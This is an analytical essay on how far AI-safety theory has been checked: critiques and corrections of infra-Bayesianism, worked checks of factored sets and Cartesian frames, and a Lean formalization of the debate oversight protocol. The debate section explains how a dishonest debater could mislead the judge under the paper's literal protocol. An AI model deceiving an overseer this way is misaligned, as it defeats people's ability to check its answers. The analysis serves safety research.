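Matolcsi chose infra-Bayesianism because it seemed the closest fit to his background in pure mathematics. He spent about three months reading and thinking about it during a fellowship for new alignment researchers. At the end he wrote that he had not come close to understanding it in real detail. In February 2023 he published his study of the guarantees together with a less technical review, which he called mostly critical. The review received 109 points, while the study received 9.

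Kosoy and Appel set out to guarantee good behaviour in environments that no hypothesis describes exactly. Matolcsi tested how far the regret theorems achieve this by looking for foolish policies that the theorems still allow.

He began with the classical theory. Suppose every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, and one of the agent's two actions costs $1 a round while the other is free. A policy could take the costly action for as long as the tosses alternate between heads and tails, then switch permanently to the free one. With any fixed bias the alternation soon breaks, so the policy wastes little more than $2 on average, which is negligible over a long life. The policy therefore counts as having learned the whole class of hypotheses. But if the coin always alternates, the agent pays $1 every round forever.

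The same policy can satisfy the infra-Bayesian definition. Suppose each tails also costs the agent $3, and each law confines the chance of tails to some range. If the law doesn't let Murphy make tails certain, the alternation breaks sooner or later, as before. If it does, Murphy could keep the alternation going, at an average cost to the agent of $2.50 a round, but prefers tails every time, which costs the agent $3 a round. The alternation is therefore never the worst case for long, and the policy has low regret under every law. But in a real environment that happens to alternate, the agent still pays for the foolish action forever.

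Richer laws remove some of these failures, and Matolcsi found that they give an advantage over the classical theory. In one example, tails comes up exactly on rounds whose number is square-free, meaning that no square above 1 divides it. Every classical hypothesis with finitely many states makes a long run of this sequence vanishingly unlikely, so a classical agent may have learned its class and still behave foolishly when it sees such a run. An infra-Bayesian agent can cover much of the pattern with a simple law that requires heads on every round divisible by 4 or 9 and allows anything on the others.

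Under this law Murphy could produce tails on two thirds of all rounds, while the square-free sequence has tails on about 60.8%. If Murphy switches to that sequence, the agent saves about 18 cents a round on tails but loses $1 a round through its foolish action. Murphy therefore gains from the switch, so a policy with that weakness has high regret under the law. An agent that has learned the law can't have the weakness, even though square-free numbers aren't part of the law. Matolcsi considered this the main hope of the theory, but nobody had shown that a manageable set of laws would cover most environments an agent might meet.

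Policies that are optimal for a given prior do somewhat better, though he found a problem with them too. With a contrived prior, an agent can be fooled by Morse code messages that promise a large reward later if it gives up some reward now. When the promised reward doesn't arrive, the agent receives a new message with an apology and another promise. It keeps complying because its other hypotheses make the messages so improbable. Infra-Bayesian agents are vulnerable to the same trick.

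His most memorable example is a hot stove. An agent has learned that the stove burns its hand, and it assumes the worst about anything its laws don't cover. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If these pleasant surprises outweigh a burn, no law in its class can explain them as Murphy's bait. We can then no longer use the regret bound to predict what the agent will do, and it may touch the stove again.

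Someone had suggested adding laws that limit how much the agent loses on average from events unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objected that such a law needs a time frame. A long enough run of bad luck will eventually break any law about a fixed number of rounds, and a law about the agent's whole life would have to include the discount factor γ, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. To show why such laws are excluded, he described one under which a stove burns the agent for half its life and afterwards turns things to gold. The agent could test this law only by spending half its life touching stoves.

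Kosoy replied that Matolcsi had misread the stove example, because an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and an agent cannot learn without exploring. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times, and that good weather elsewhere should not cancel what it had learned. Kosoy conceded that a regret bound does not rule out the behaviour, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that is still plausible and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if the best policy under some plausible hypothesis included doing so.

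She then proposed a stricter requirement, under which the agent's policy must converge to one that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She withdrew it in a later reply, writing that it made no sense. A broad law and a more specific one can both be true of the same environment, and in general no policy is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never rule out every hypothesis on which touching it helps. The exchange, which took place under a post with four comments, improved both authors' understanding of what the theorems guarantee.

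Matolcsi judged the provable guarantees "pretty weak" but thought the theory plausibly brought researchers closer to the goal. In the companion review he wrote that it had many definitions and conjectures, but very few proven properties of infra-Bayesian agents that could not also be proved for AIXI, the standard idealized Bayesian agent. He found this unsurprising, since only two people had worked on the theory for a few years. He advised newcomers to try inventing their own framework before spending months on this one. He reported that Kosoy agreed there was no strong evidence yet that the theory would be especially fruitful.

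His counterexamples concern what readers might hope Kosoy's theorems imply, and they are short enough for others to check. He did not report an error in any of the theorems themselves. He was one of the few outsiders with both the training and several months to spend, and even he did not check the longest proofs.

### The corrections on record

Appel and Kosoy caught at least one failure before publication. Appel had planned a short summary of Kosoy's older posts on what she called incomplete models, but when he worked through the details, he found that the approach "didn't really work". Kosoy then found the present definitions. By their own account, almost all the ideas and theorems were Kosoy's, while Appel wrote everything up and filled in her proof sketches. Each theorem in the sequence has therefore had at least one reader who had to understand every step, though that reader was a co-author.

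Appel and Kosoy have since replaced some of what they published. The introduction now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete, and its "belief functions" are now called laws. They also changed their treatment of problems in which somebody predicts the agent's behaviour, such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills an opaque box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Originally they used what they called the Nirvana trick, which represented each possible prediction by a separate environment and gave the agent an enormous or infinite reward if it ever acted against the prediction. Murphy avoids any environment where that could happen, so only correct predictions remain.

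One forum member objected that the trick only returns what its users put in, since they add impossible cases and then make sure the agent ignores them. Kosoy answered that newer definitions make the trick unnecessary. She also thought the objection missed the main result, which is that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while a classical learner may not. The result requires, roughly, that outcomes don't depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Larsen's counterexample, in which the agent can see into the box, violates this condition. Matolcsi considered that a minor problem that a little randomness would fix. Kosoy first replied that agents should not be expected to succeed in such cases. She added a correction after someone pointed out that she had mischaracterized the physicalist version of the theory, which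 does succeed in some of them.

harfe's correction is the easiest to verify. Kosoy had conjectured a condition under which an option is the unique best choice for some infra-Bayesian decision-maker, where each option is itself a set of distributions. harfe considered a menu of coins, one for each number x from 0 to 1, where the chance of heads is known only to lie between 0 and x. The coin with x = 1 meets Kosoy's condition. But its set contains all the others, and a worst case over a larger set can't be better than one over a smaller set inside it. Whatever the bet, a coin with a smaller x does at least as well, so the coin with x = 1 is never the unique best choice. harfe suggested a stronger condition that might save the conjecture.

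The best-known problem is in infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy published in November 2021. An agent in this branch describes the universe as a physicist would, without giving itself a special place, and its utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have a value below zero, a constraint Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. An agent that obeys it would accept an offer to create people and torture them in return for one child's ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torture counts as zero.

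The proofs establish this consequence, so checking them more carefully would not remove it. Kosoy has called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She has also suggested that in a finite universe an agent would create little suffering, because it could use the same resources for something valuable. Matolcsi objected that an agent could still run labour camps if they sped up its expansion, and for this reason he regarded physicalism as basically a failed framework.

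Two months later, in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), he argued that the problem also affects the original theory if torturing many identical copies of a person is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. An infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst of whatever it cannot observe, so it assumes that countless copies of any possible torture already exist, perhaps inside quarks. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies and a trillion already exist, one more adds only half a millionth of the badness of the first. The agent has no reason to assume that copies of the ice cream exist, so the ice cream keeps its full value.

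Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because the assumption gives hypotheses convenient properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. She conjectured that learning needs these properties. Her reply seems logically right, because a law that limits what happens in unobserved places would block the argument. But Matolcsi had identified an assumption that users of the theory need to examine, and a line-by-line check of the proofs would probably have missed it.

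In April 2025 Marcus Ogren posted *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the main proposal for removing the theory's best-known flaw. A year later the post had 43 points and no comments, so nobody had publicly scrutinized the proposal on the forum where it appeared.

None of these corrections overturns a published theorem. They concern a conjecture, a proposed requirement, a remark in a discussion, and definitions that the authors improved themselves. No one has reported errors in the proofs. The proofs may be sound, since Kosoy and Appel are careful mathematicians and worked through them together, but it may also be that hardly anyone else has read them. No one had reported an error in the 2025 resampling theorem about natural latents either until two people spent 20 hours on it, and its proof was far shorter.

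### Bandit papers and a rewrite

Since 2023 Kosoy and Appel have put much of their effort into papers that specialists in learning theory can read without the forum posts. Both main papers appeared first as preprints, Kosoy's on imprecise bandits in May 2024 and their joint paper on robust decision-making in April 2025. Papers in a standard form can reach people who can judge them, although preprint servers don't assign referees.

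The bandits paper is about how fast an agent can learn. Kosoy has written that learnability alone is easy to prove using blind trial and error, but that this misses the point of exploiting regularities in the world. In early work on these bandits, she found an algorithm whose total regret over n rounds grows roughly with the square root of n, and only with the logarithm of n when there is a clear gap between the best option and the rest. Classical bandits have the same kinds of rates, so specialists can compare these results with familiar ones.

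The joint paper is more general. It builds on a theory by Dylan Foster and others that measures how well an agent can trade off earning rewards now against finding out which hypothesis is true. According to *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025), the post that announced the paper, Foster's theory is the most general known theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning, and its bounds are close to the best possible. Appel and Kosoy extend it to hypotheses that are sets of distributions, though their bounds are not quite as tight. Specialists who know Foster's theory can check the extension against it, including the special case where every set contains a single distribution.

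Some support also comes from outside the group. Kosoy has pointed out that a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues can be read as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes with visible states. Tian and colleagues had no stake in infra-Bayesianism.

The papers cover the learning theory of plain sets of distributions, and the bandit results use an even narrower kind of set. They don't need most of the 2020 apparatus of weighted distributions with extra payoffs. Kosoy has said it is unclear how much of that generality the theory requires, and has doubted whether the learning guarantees need a good update rule. The papers also leave out physicalism and infra-Bayesian logic. A referee who approved every line of both papers would have checked little of the 153 minutes of proofs.

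Gelb's rewrite covers more of the original material. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute commissioned it, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. Between May and December 2025 she published five main posts covering, in order, the motivation, reinforcement learning, sets of distributions, decision processes and Newcomb's problem. Four have separate proof sections, with a combined estimated reading time of 24 minutes. A reader can thus check the basic results in current notation and in a small fraction of the time that the original proofs require.

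The notice on the 2020 introduction now sends newcomers to Gelb's version, but adds that the old sequence contains some results not covered anywhere else. Anyone who wants to check those results still has to learn the obsolete notation and work through Appel's original proofs.

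## Factored sets and Cartesian frames: results that others could redo

Garrabrant's two frameworks are easier to check than infra-Bayesianism. Many of their basic objects are finite, so a reader can write out a small example, and a table with four cells may be enough to refute a general claim. Readers found several mistakes in Cartesian frames, the earlier framework, this way. Nobody seems to have reported an error in the main theorem about finite factored sets, and Garrabrant has since reworked the theory with other researchers.

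### Histories and orthogonality

A partition sorts outcomes into groups, so it works like a variable. A finite factored set is a finite set of outcomes together with a collection of partitions, called factors. If you choose one group from each factor, exactly one outcome must belong to all the chosen groups, and a factor can't consist of a single group. For two coin tosses, the outcomes are HH, HT, TH and TT, and the factors can be the first toss and the second toss.

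The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The history of the first toss contains only that toss, while the history of "whether the tosses match" contains both. Garrabrant says that X is before Y if Y's history includes all of X's, so the first toss is before "whether the tosses match". X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. The two tosses are orthogonal, but neither is orthogonal to "whether the tosses match".

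Conditioning makes this harder. Suppose we learn that the tosses match, which leaves only HH and TT. We can now work out the first toss from either toss, so there is no longer a single smallest set of factors that determines it. Garrabrant therefore also requires that copying the chosen factors from one remaining outcome and all the other factors from another always gives a remaining outcome. Copying the first toss from HH and the second from TT gives HT, which we have ruled out, so neither toss is enough by itself. Given a match, the history of each toss contains both tosses, so the tosses are not orthogonal. In general, X and Y are orthogonal given Z if their histories are disjoint within every group of Z.

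Garrabrant calls the function that builds such mixed outcomes a chimera function, and he lists eleven rules for it with the proof "Trivial". A reader can check all eleven with a four-row table. Each rule uses at most two sets of factors, C and D, so the rows cover a factor that is in both sets, only in C, only in D, or in neither. In every row, both sides of each rule copy the factor from the same outcome, so the rules hold.

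### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant's fundamental theorem connects these definitions to probability. Let X, Y and Z be partitions of a finite factored set. Then X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x∩z) · P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z) · P(z)

for all groups x, y and z of the three partitions, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The equation is the usual condition for X and Y to be independent given Z.

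The word "every" is essential. The first toss shares a factor with the variable for whether the tosses match, so by the theorem some distribution makes them dependent. If the second coin lands heads 60% of the time, the tosses match 60% of the time after a first head and 40% of the time after a first tail. But if the second coin is fair, the chance of a match is one half either way, so the two variables are independent even though they are not orthogonal.

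The proof represents events as polynomials. We give every value of every factor its own symbol, here h₁, t₁, h₂ and t₂. An event's polynomial has one term for each outcome in the event, so the polynomial for a match is h₁h₂ + t₁t₂. Replacing the symbols with their probabilities gives the probability of the event. The polynomial for all four outcomes is (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂), a product of one polynomial for each toss. We can't split the polynomial for a match, because once we know the tosses match, the result of one determines the other.

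Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z. Within any group z, we can then divide the factors into two sets, one containing the history of X and the other the history of Y. All four polynomials in the equation split along this division, and both sides are the same product of four pieces, so they are equal whatever the probabilities.

For the converse, suppose the equation holds in every distribution. Any positive values for the symbols can be rescaled to give a distribution, so the two sides agree for all positive values and are therefore the same polynomial. Now suppose that within some group z a factor b is in both histories, and take the irreducible piece of z's polynomial that involves b. This piece divides the product of the polynomials for x∩z and y∩z, for every x and y. Like a prime number, an irreducible polynomial that divides a product must divide one of the polynomials multiplied.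 So the piece divides the polynomial for x∩z for every x, or the one for y∩z for every y. If it does so for every x, the factors in that piece make no difference to X within z, which contradicts b being in X's history. The same reasoning applies to Y.

When there is nothing to condition on, a more elementary argument confirms the converse. Suppose X and Y both depend on the same factor, say a die, but are independent in every distribution. We can choose a value x of X, a value y of Y and a distribution for the other factors so that the probabilities of x and y both vary with the face of the die. Now we load the die so that it shows only two faces, each half the time. X and Y are independent when the die always shows one of these faces, and they must also be independent in the mixture. By a line of algebra, the two faces must then give x the same probability or y the same probability. This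 holds for any two faces. Some two faces give x different probabilities, so they must give y the same probability. Since the probability of y varies, some third face gives y a different probability than those two do. It must then give x the same probability as each of them, which is impossible because they give x different probabilities.

### Checks that anyone can run

The method that gave 61 factorizations for a six-element set works for sets of any size and grids with any number of dimensions. If a grid has sides of equal length, we also divide by the number of ways to swap them. Four elements fit a two-by-two grid in 24/(2 × 2 × 2) = 3 ways, and the trivial factorization brings the total to 4. Eight elements fit a two-by-four grid in 840 ways and a two-by-two-by-two grid in another 840, so the total with the trivial factorization is 1,681. The method reproduces every entry in Garrabrant's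 table, which goes up to 25 elements and includes a 22-digit number for 24. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not already have the sequence, and added it in April 2021.

Counting factorizations is a good test of whether a reader has understood the definition. Someone who allowed factors with a single group would count each factorization twice, once with such a factor and once without, and get 122 for six elements instead of 61. But the counts don't involve histories, orthogonality or probability, so every number in the table would be correct even if the fundamental theorem were false.

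A short program can test the theorem for two coin tosses. The four outcomes have 15 partitions, so there are 3,375 ways to choose X, Y and Z. For each choice, the program works out the histories, then multiplies out the polynomials and checks whether the two sides of the equation are identical. This settles the theorem for two tosses, even though the theorem covers infinitely many distributions.

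Testing the equation with random numbers is nearly decisive. Both sides have degree 4, so if they are different polynomials and we replace each symbol with a random whole number from one to a million, the chance that they agree is at most four in a million. Because the identity is exact, a failure would not look like a rounding error, unlike violations of the resampling theorem about natural latents, which appeared only at extreme probabilities.

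Exactness also prevents many arguments about what a theorem means. In a factored set, two histories either share a factor or they don't. By contrast, readers of the Telephone theorem had to ask in what sense its summaries converge, and anyone using an approximate natural latent has to decide how large an error is acceptable.

Checking small cases doesn't prove the general theorem, and exhaustive testing soon takes a lot of computation. Three coin tosses have eight outcomes, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways, giving about 71 billion choices of X, Y and Z. For larger sets, a reader has to rely on the proof.

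### From independence to time

Garrabrant wants to use the theorem to infer the order of events from data. His first example has two bits, X and Y, and a third variable V that records whether they are equal. Suppose that in the data X is independent of V, and V is not constant. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of V. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and all of X's history must be in Y's. The same argument with X and V exchanged shows that V's history is also in Y's. Because V is not constant, its history has at least one factor, which is in Y's history but not in X's. X is therefore strictly before Y in every factored set that fits the data.

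Each step fits on one line, and the conclusion is surprising because a correlation between two variables doesn't normally show which came first. The method infers more by considering V, a variable that an analyst using Pearl's approach might never have included.

The noisy line from the first section can test the method. X is a coin toss, Y is the result that arrives, and V records whether the line transmitted it correctly. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the line reverses one result in ten. X is then independent of V, but Y is not, because a received heads is wrong about 4.5% of the time and a received tails about 20.6%. The method correctly places X before Y.

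The argument breaks down if the coin is fair. An arriving head and an arriving tail are then each wrong 10% of the time, so Y is independent of V as well. By the same argument, Y is now also strictly before X, and no factored set can satisfy both conclusions. The theorem is still true, because it concerns independence in every distribution. An analyst has data from only one distribution and has to assume that no independence in those data is a coincidence. Pearl's theory needs a similar assumption. Exact coincidences are rare, but in a small sample a coin that lands heads 51% of the time would look much the same as a fair one.

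A second example has three bits, and its data imply that X comes before Y and Y before Z. To prove that the data are consistent, Garrabrant constructs a factored set with twelve outcomes. One factor fixes X, another fixes whether X and Y are equal, and the third sets Z to 0, sets it to 1, or makes it a copy of Y. He writes "It is easy to verify" before several of the required histories, and a reader can check them by hand because there are so few outcomes.

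### Four cells against a "trivial" claim

The mistakes on record are in Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant published as a series of posts in late 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Each cell contains the resulting world. The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the set if it can do both.

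Garrabrant also defined a sum of two frames, in which the agent chooses which of two games to play. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, originally claimed that, apart from a degenerate case, the agent controls exactly those sets in the sum that it controls in at least one of the two games. Ramana Kumar, who later exposed the 2026 bug in Lean's kernel, replied with a counterexample that has two possible worlds, x and y:

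| | Agent's option | Environment plays a | Environment plays b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game C | a | y | x |
| Game C | b | x | x |
| Game D | a | x | y |
| Game D | b | y | y |

The agent can guarantee x but not y in game C, and y but not x in game D, so it controls nothing in either game. But if it can choose the game, it can bring about x by playing option b in C, or y by playing option b in D, so it has full control over which world results.

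Garrabrant agreed and deleted the claim, calling it quite a mistake, though one that luckily seemed self-contained. "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs," he added. Early versions of the theory dealt only with what an agent can ensure, and the corresponding claim about ensuring is true. Control also requires the ability to prevent, and an agent in the sum can take one of these abilities from each game. Anyone who tried two-by-two tables could have found the error, but readers have little reason to check a proof described as trivial.

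Kumar went on to leave nine comments on the tenth post, Garrabrant's *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing* (2020). Most pointed out errors in symbols, which Garrabrant corrected. Two were about the mathematics. One concerned a claim that stated a relation between two frames backwards, and the other concerned a claim that lacked the condition that the agent has at least one option.

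The missing condition is easy to overlook. "Externalizing" a feature of the world means treating the part of the agent's choice that affects it as part of the environment. Garrabrant had claimed that externalizing a feature leaves the frame unchanged if the agent's choice never affects that feature. An agent with no options satisfies this hypothesis automatically, but externalizing then produces an agent with one option and an environment with none, which is a different frame. Definitions in the next post needed a similar exception. Such cases hardly matter for interpreting the theory, but a proof that ignores them is incomplete, and a proof assistant would not accept it.

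A small table can settle a disagreement quickly, as a five-comment exchange in the same thread shows. Another reader sketched a proof that an agent can always observe a feature once it has been externalized. Garrabrant replied with a counterexample in which an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment determines whether it rains. The agent's choice has no effect on the rain, so externalizing the rain changes nothing, and the agent still can't make its decision depend on the weather. The reader applied the definitions to this example and got a different answer. Garrabrant pointed to the step where their reasoning differed, and the reader realized they had misread a definition.

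In his comments under the two posts, Kumar noticed arguments missing from functions and remarked that some frames Garrabrant called isomorphic were equal. Someone might make such comments while translating every line into a formal language, but these don't mention HOL4 or any other proof assistant, so they are evidence of careful reading and not of a formalization.

### Who has reworked factored sets

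Several people have explained or developed factored sets since 2021. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) represents a factored set as a box with one dimension for each factor, and includes exercises. A forum moderator who featured the post wrote that the exercises had helped them absorb the definitions. Wache's post has 183 points on LessWrong, more than the 151 for Garrabrant's own announcement of the theory. The post in Garrabrant's sequence on conditional orthogonality, the hardest definition, has 29 points and two comments.

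Thomas Kehrenberg noticed that other people had written little about the formalism. In *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, he tried it on standard examples from Pearl's theory. He already understood them well in Pearl's terms, so he could tell whether the new definitions handled them sensibly. This is evidence about the definitions more than the proofs. He warned that his examples don't use the framework's more exciting properties, and he left out the machinery for inferring time.

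The most substantial reworking is *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which presents the theory as an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows in Pearl's approach. Causal graphs work well when an analyst knows the relevant variables and they are all at the same level of abstraction. Factored space models are meant to cover several levels at once, including cases where one variable is an exact function of another, such as "hot or cold" being a function of temperature.

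The central theorem has the same form as the one from 2021. Garrabrant and colleagues define structural independence and prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under all distributions that keep the factors independent of one another. They present this as a new framework, not as a correction of the old one. The paper is good evidence that the 2021 fundamental theorem is sound, because the six people who rebuilt the theory around its counterpart would probably have noticed a serious flaw in the original.

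The paper is not an independent check, because Garrabrant is its first author. Three of his five coauthors, Wache, Sam Eisenstat and Matthias Mayer, also list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an affiliation. Wache had already explained the theory to others, and Mayer had published his own reformulation of it on LessWrong. Leon Lang, of the University of Amsterdam, had earlier formalized Wentworth's generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, so he had experience making somebody else's forum mathematics precise. The coauthors could all question Garrabrant's arguments, but they could also ask him what he meant. The paper came out as a preprint, so no referee had to approve it before its release.

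Checking becomes harder again with infinite sets. Garrabrant left them out of the 2021 paper, partly because many definitions can be extended to them in more than one way. He has suggested that the fundamental theorem still holds when there are finitely many factors, even if those factors have infinitely many values, but not when there are infinitely many factors. If so, the theory could describe the position of a point but not the shape of an arbitrary curve. Nobody can settle such questions by listing cases, and the proof for finite sets would need to be replaced because it adds up one term for each outcome.

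No formalization of factored sets in Lean, Isabelle or HOL seems to have appeared by late 2026. The finite theory would be comparatively easy to formalize, especially now that language models can write long Lean proofs. It needs partitions, polynomials in several variables and unique factorization, all of which Mathlib has. Whoever formalized it would still have to write the definition of a conditional history, but Lean would catch at least one likely mistake in it. If they forgot the requirement about mixing outcomes, they could not prove that a smallest set of factors exists, because two matching coin tosses are a counterexample.

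## A debate protocol formalized by hand

One theorem about AI safety was formalized in Lean before language models could write long formal proofs. Geoffrey Irving, one of the theorem's three authors, wrote the code mainly to learn Lean 4, and Google DeepMind published it in November 2023. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) described the theorem as fairly simple and the original paper as "just a baby step".

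Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long for people to check. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides who wins. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for rules under which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation, while people judge only a small part of the work.

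### The protocol and its theorem

In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. People have to judge whether a study has a clear flaw, and they may disagree. The theory represents their judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each yes-or-no question at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for that question.

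Debater A claims that the plan leads to the answer "yes", and debater B disputes this. A carries out the plan in T small steps, each of which produces one bit:

1. A states the probability that the next bit is 1. If three quarters of raters would call a study flawed, the honest figure is 0.75.
2. A and B each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. The bit is 1 if the result is no larger than A's stated probability. Neither debater can bias the result if the other picks at random.
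3. B lets the step stand or stops the debate to challenge A's probability.
4. If B stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to the oracle many times. A wins if the share of "yes" answers is close to the stated probability. If B never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

Small errors can add up. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 questions, every rater would say "yes" to each, and the conclusion is "yes" only if all the answers are. Lowering the probability of each "yes" by 0.001 reduces the chance of a "yes" conclusion from 100% to 37%. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. K is 1,000 in this example, and 1 if the conclusion repeats the answer to a single question.

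Suppose the plan yields "yes" more than two thirds of the time when "yes" is right, and less than one third of the time when "yes" is wrong. Then, by the theorem, an honest A defending a correct "yes" wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. If "yes" is wrong, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict brings these bounds as close to 1 and 0, respectively, as desired.

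An honest A wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.634. The 1/150 allows for small errors in A's probabilities, and the two factors of 49/50 allow for sampling errors. For a dishonest A, the corresponding error terms are 1/150, 1/25 and 1/50. Adding these to 1/3 bounds its probability of winning at 2/5.

Each honest debater needs time proportional to K²T log T. The judge needs a number of oracle queries proportional to K², which does not grow with the length of the plan. This saves queries only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The constants are also large. When K is 1, the paper's judge makes 192 × 150² × ln 100 queries, or about 20 million. Debate would then save queries only on a plan that involved more judgements than that, though a tighter analysis could probably lower the figure.

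The theorem covers only work that a person could have checked by reading all of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments whose flaws are too well hidden for an honest opponent to find efficiently. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with one.

### Which files a reader has to trust

The project's README, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists seven files. Lean checks the proofs in all of them, so a reader who wants to know what Irving proved can skip a good deal:

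| File | Contents | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Prob/Defs | Probability distributions | Definitions |
| Comp/Defs | Random computations that can query oracles | Definitions |
| Comp/Oracle | The model of computation and the Lipschitz condition | Definitions |
| Debate/Protocol | The protocol, the honest players and what counts as correct | Everything |
| Debate/Correct | The final theorems | Statements |
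| Debate/Cost | The number of queries each player makes | Statements |
| Debate/Details | Steps of the proof | Nothing |

The definitions are short. Irving defined probability distributions for himself, as a finite list of probabilities with proofs that none is negative and that they add up to 1. Mathlib has a more general version, but using it would have required him to prove repeatedly that averages exist. A computation can return a value, draw a random sample or query an oracle. Queries are its only access to the oracle, so Lean can count them. The protocol takes about twenty lines. Alice states a probability, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, Vera, the judge, decides.

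Eric Wieser reviewed the code, and Irving credited him with making it much better. When Irving announced the result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and admitted that the statement was "pretty lazy". The paper gives soundness as 2/5 because it measures how often a dishonest A wins, while Irving's figure measures how often an honest B wins. The two figures are consistent, but anyone used to the paper's convention would have taken Irving's to mean that false claims succeed up to 60% of the time.

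### What the code changes

Irving and his coauthors acknowledge several differences between the Lean formalization and the paper. They use different constants in the two, and advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. The Lean protocol uses an outside source of randomness, so it doesn't cover the step in which the debaters generate a random number together. It counts oracle queries but not other computing time or memory. The formal theorem requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, while the paper requires it for all inputs, so the formal theorem is slightly stronger in this respect.

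Another, more important difference is missing from the README. Read literally, the paper's protocol fails on a simple plan that writes down a 0, copies it 10,000 times and reports the last copy. The plan never consults the oracle, so changing the oracle has no effect and K can be 1. With K = 1, the judge overlooks any error smaller than 1/600. A dishonest A can therefore claim at each copy that the next bit has a 0.001 chance of being 1, and copy honestly once a 1 appears. If B objects, the judge accepts 0.001 as close enough to zero. A 1 appears at some point with probability 99.995%, and A then wins with the wrong answer.

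The paper's proof doesn't account for this because it treats every step as a question to the oracle. The judge could recompute mechanical steps exactly, but plans that repeat a question would still have a similar problem. Suppose a plan asks one 50–50 question 20 million times and concludes "yes" only if the first half of the answers contains at least 3,200 more yeses than the second. This happens about 8% of the time. Any oracle gives a repeated question the same probability each time, so changing the oracle affects both halves equally and K stays small. But A can state 50.1% for every answer in the first half and 49.9% for every answer in the second, which produces a gap of about 20,000 yeses.

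The Lean version seems to avoid both problems. The code Irving posted has no separate mechanical steps, and it gives the players the whole string of earlier bits every time. No question comes up twice, so the Lipschitz condition has to allow for errors that vary from step to step. K is then in the thousands for the copying plan and at least in the hundreds for the repeated question, and the judge has to be correspondingly strict. The formal theorem is sound, but it assumes more than the paper does, so the code is not a check on the paper's own protocol.

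### A lemma with a twelve-year-old gap

The history of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result unrelated to AI, shows what formalizing a much harder proof by hand can reveal. The lemma concerns how quickly repeated measurements can distinguish one quantum state from others. As an example of the classical version, suppose we want to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time, and we accept a small fixed risk of wrongly rejecting the fair one. The chance of mistaking the biased coin for the fair one then shrinks roughly as 2^(−0.737n) after n tosses, where 0.737 bits is the KL divergence calculated in the first section.

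The generalized lemma replaces the biased coin with a set of quantum states, such as all unentangled states, and doesn't require the repetitions to be independent. Physicists wanted it because it would give quantum resources a counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics, with a single number determining how much of one resource can be converted into another.

Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published a proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma in a mathematical physics journal in 2010. Other researchers later reused its method in a preprint, where a reader found a mistake and traced it back to the original proof. Berta and colleagues (2022), including Brandão and Plenio, described the problem in *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*. One step maximized a function over lists of probabilities without requiring them to add up to 1. Brandão and Plenio had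 concluded that a certain variance, divided by the number of repetitions, eventually falls to 1 or below.

A calculator is enough to refute this. Suppose four outcomes have probabilities 7/8, 1/24, 1/24 and 1/24. The variance of the natural logarithm of the outcome's probability is (7/64) × (ln 21)², or 1.014, and with independent repetitions the ratio approaches that value instead of falling below 1. People built on the lemma for over a decade without noticing the mistake. Its conclusion may well have been true, so using it produced no contradictions, and the mistake was found only when others reused the argument itself. It invalidated the proofs of several published results, including the second law.

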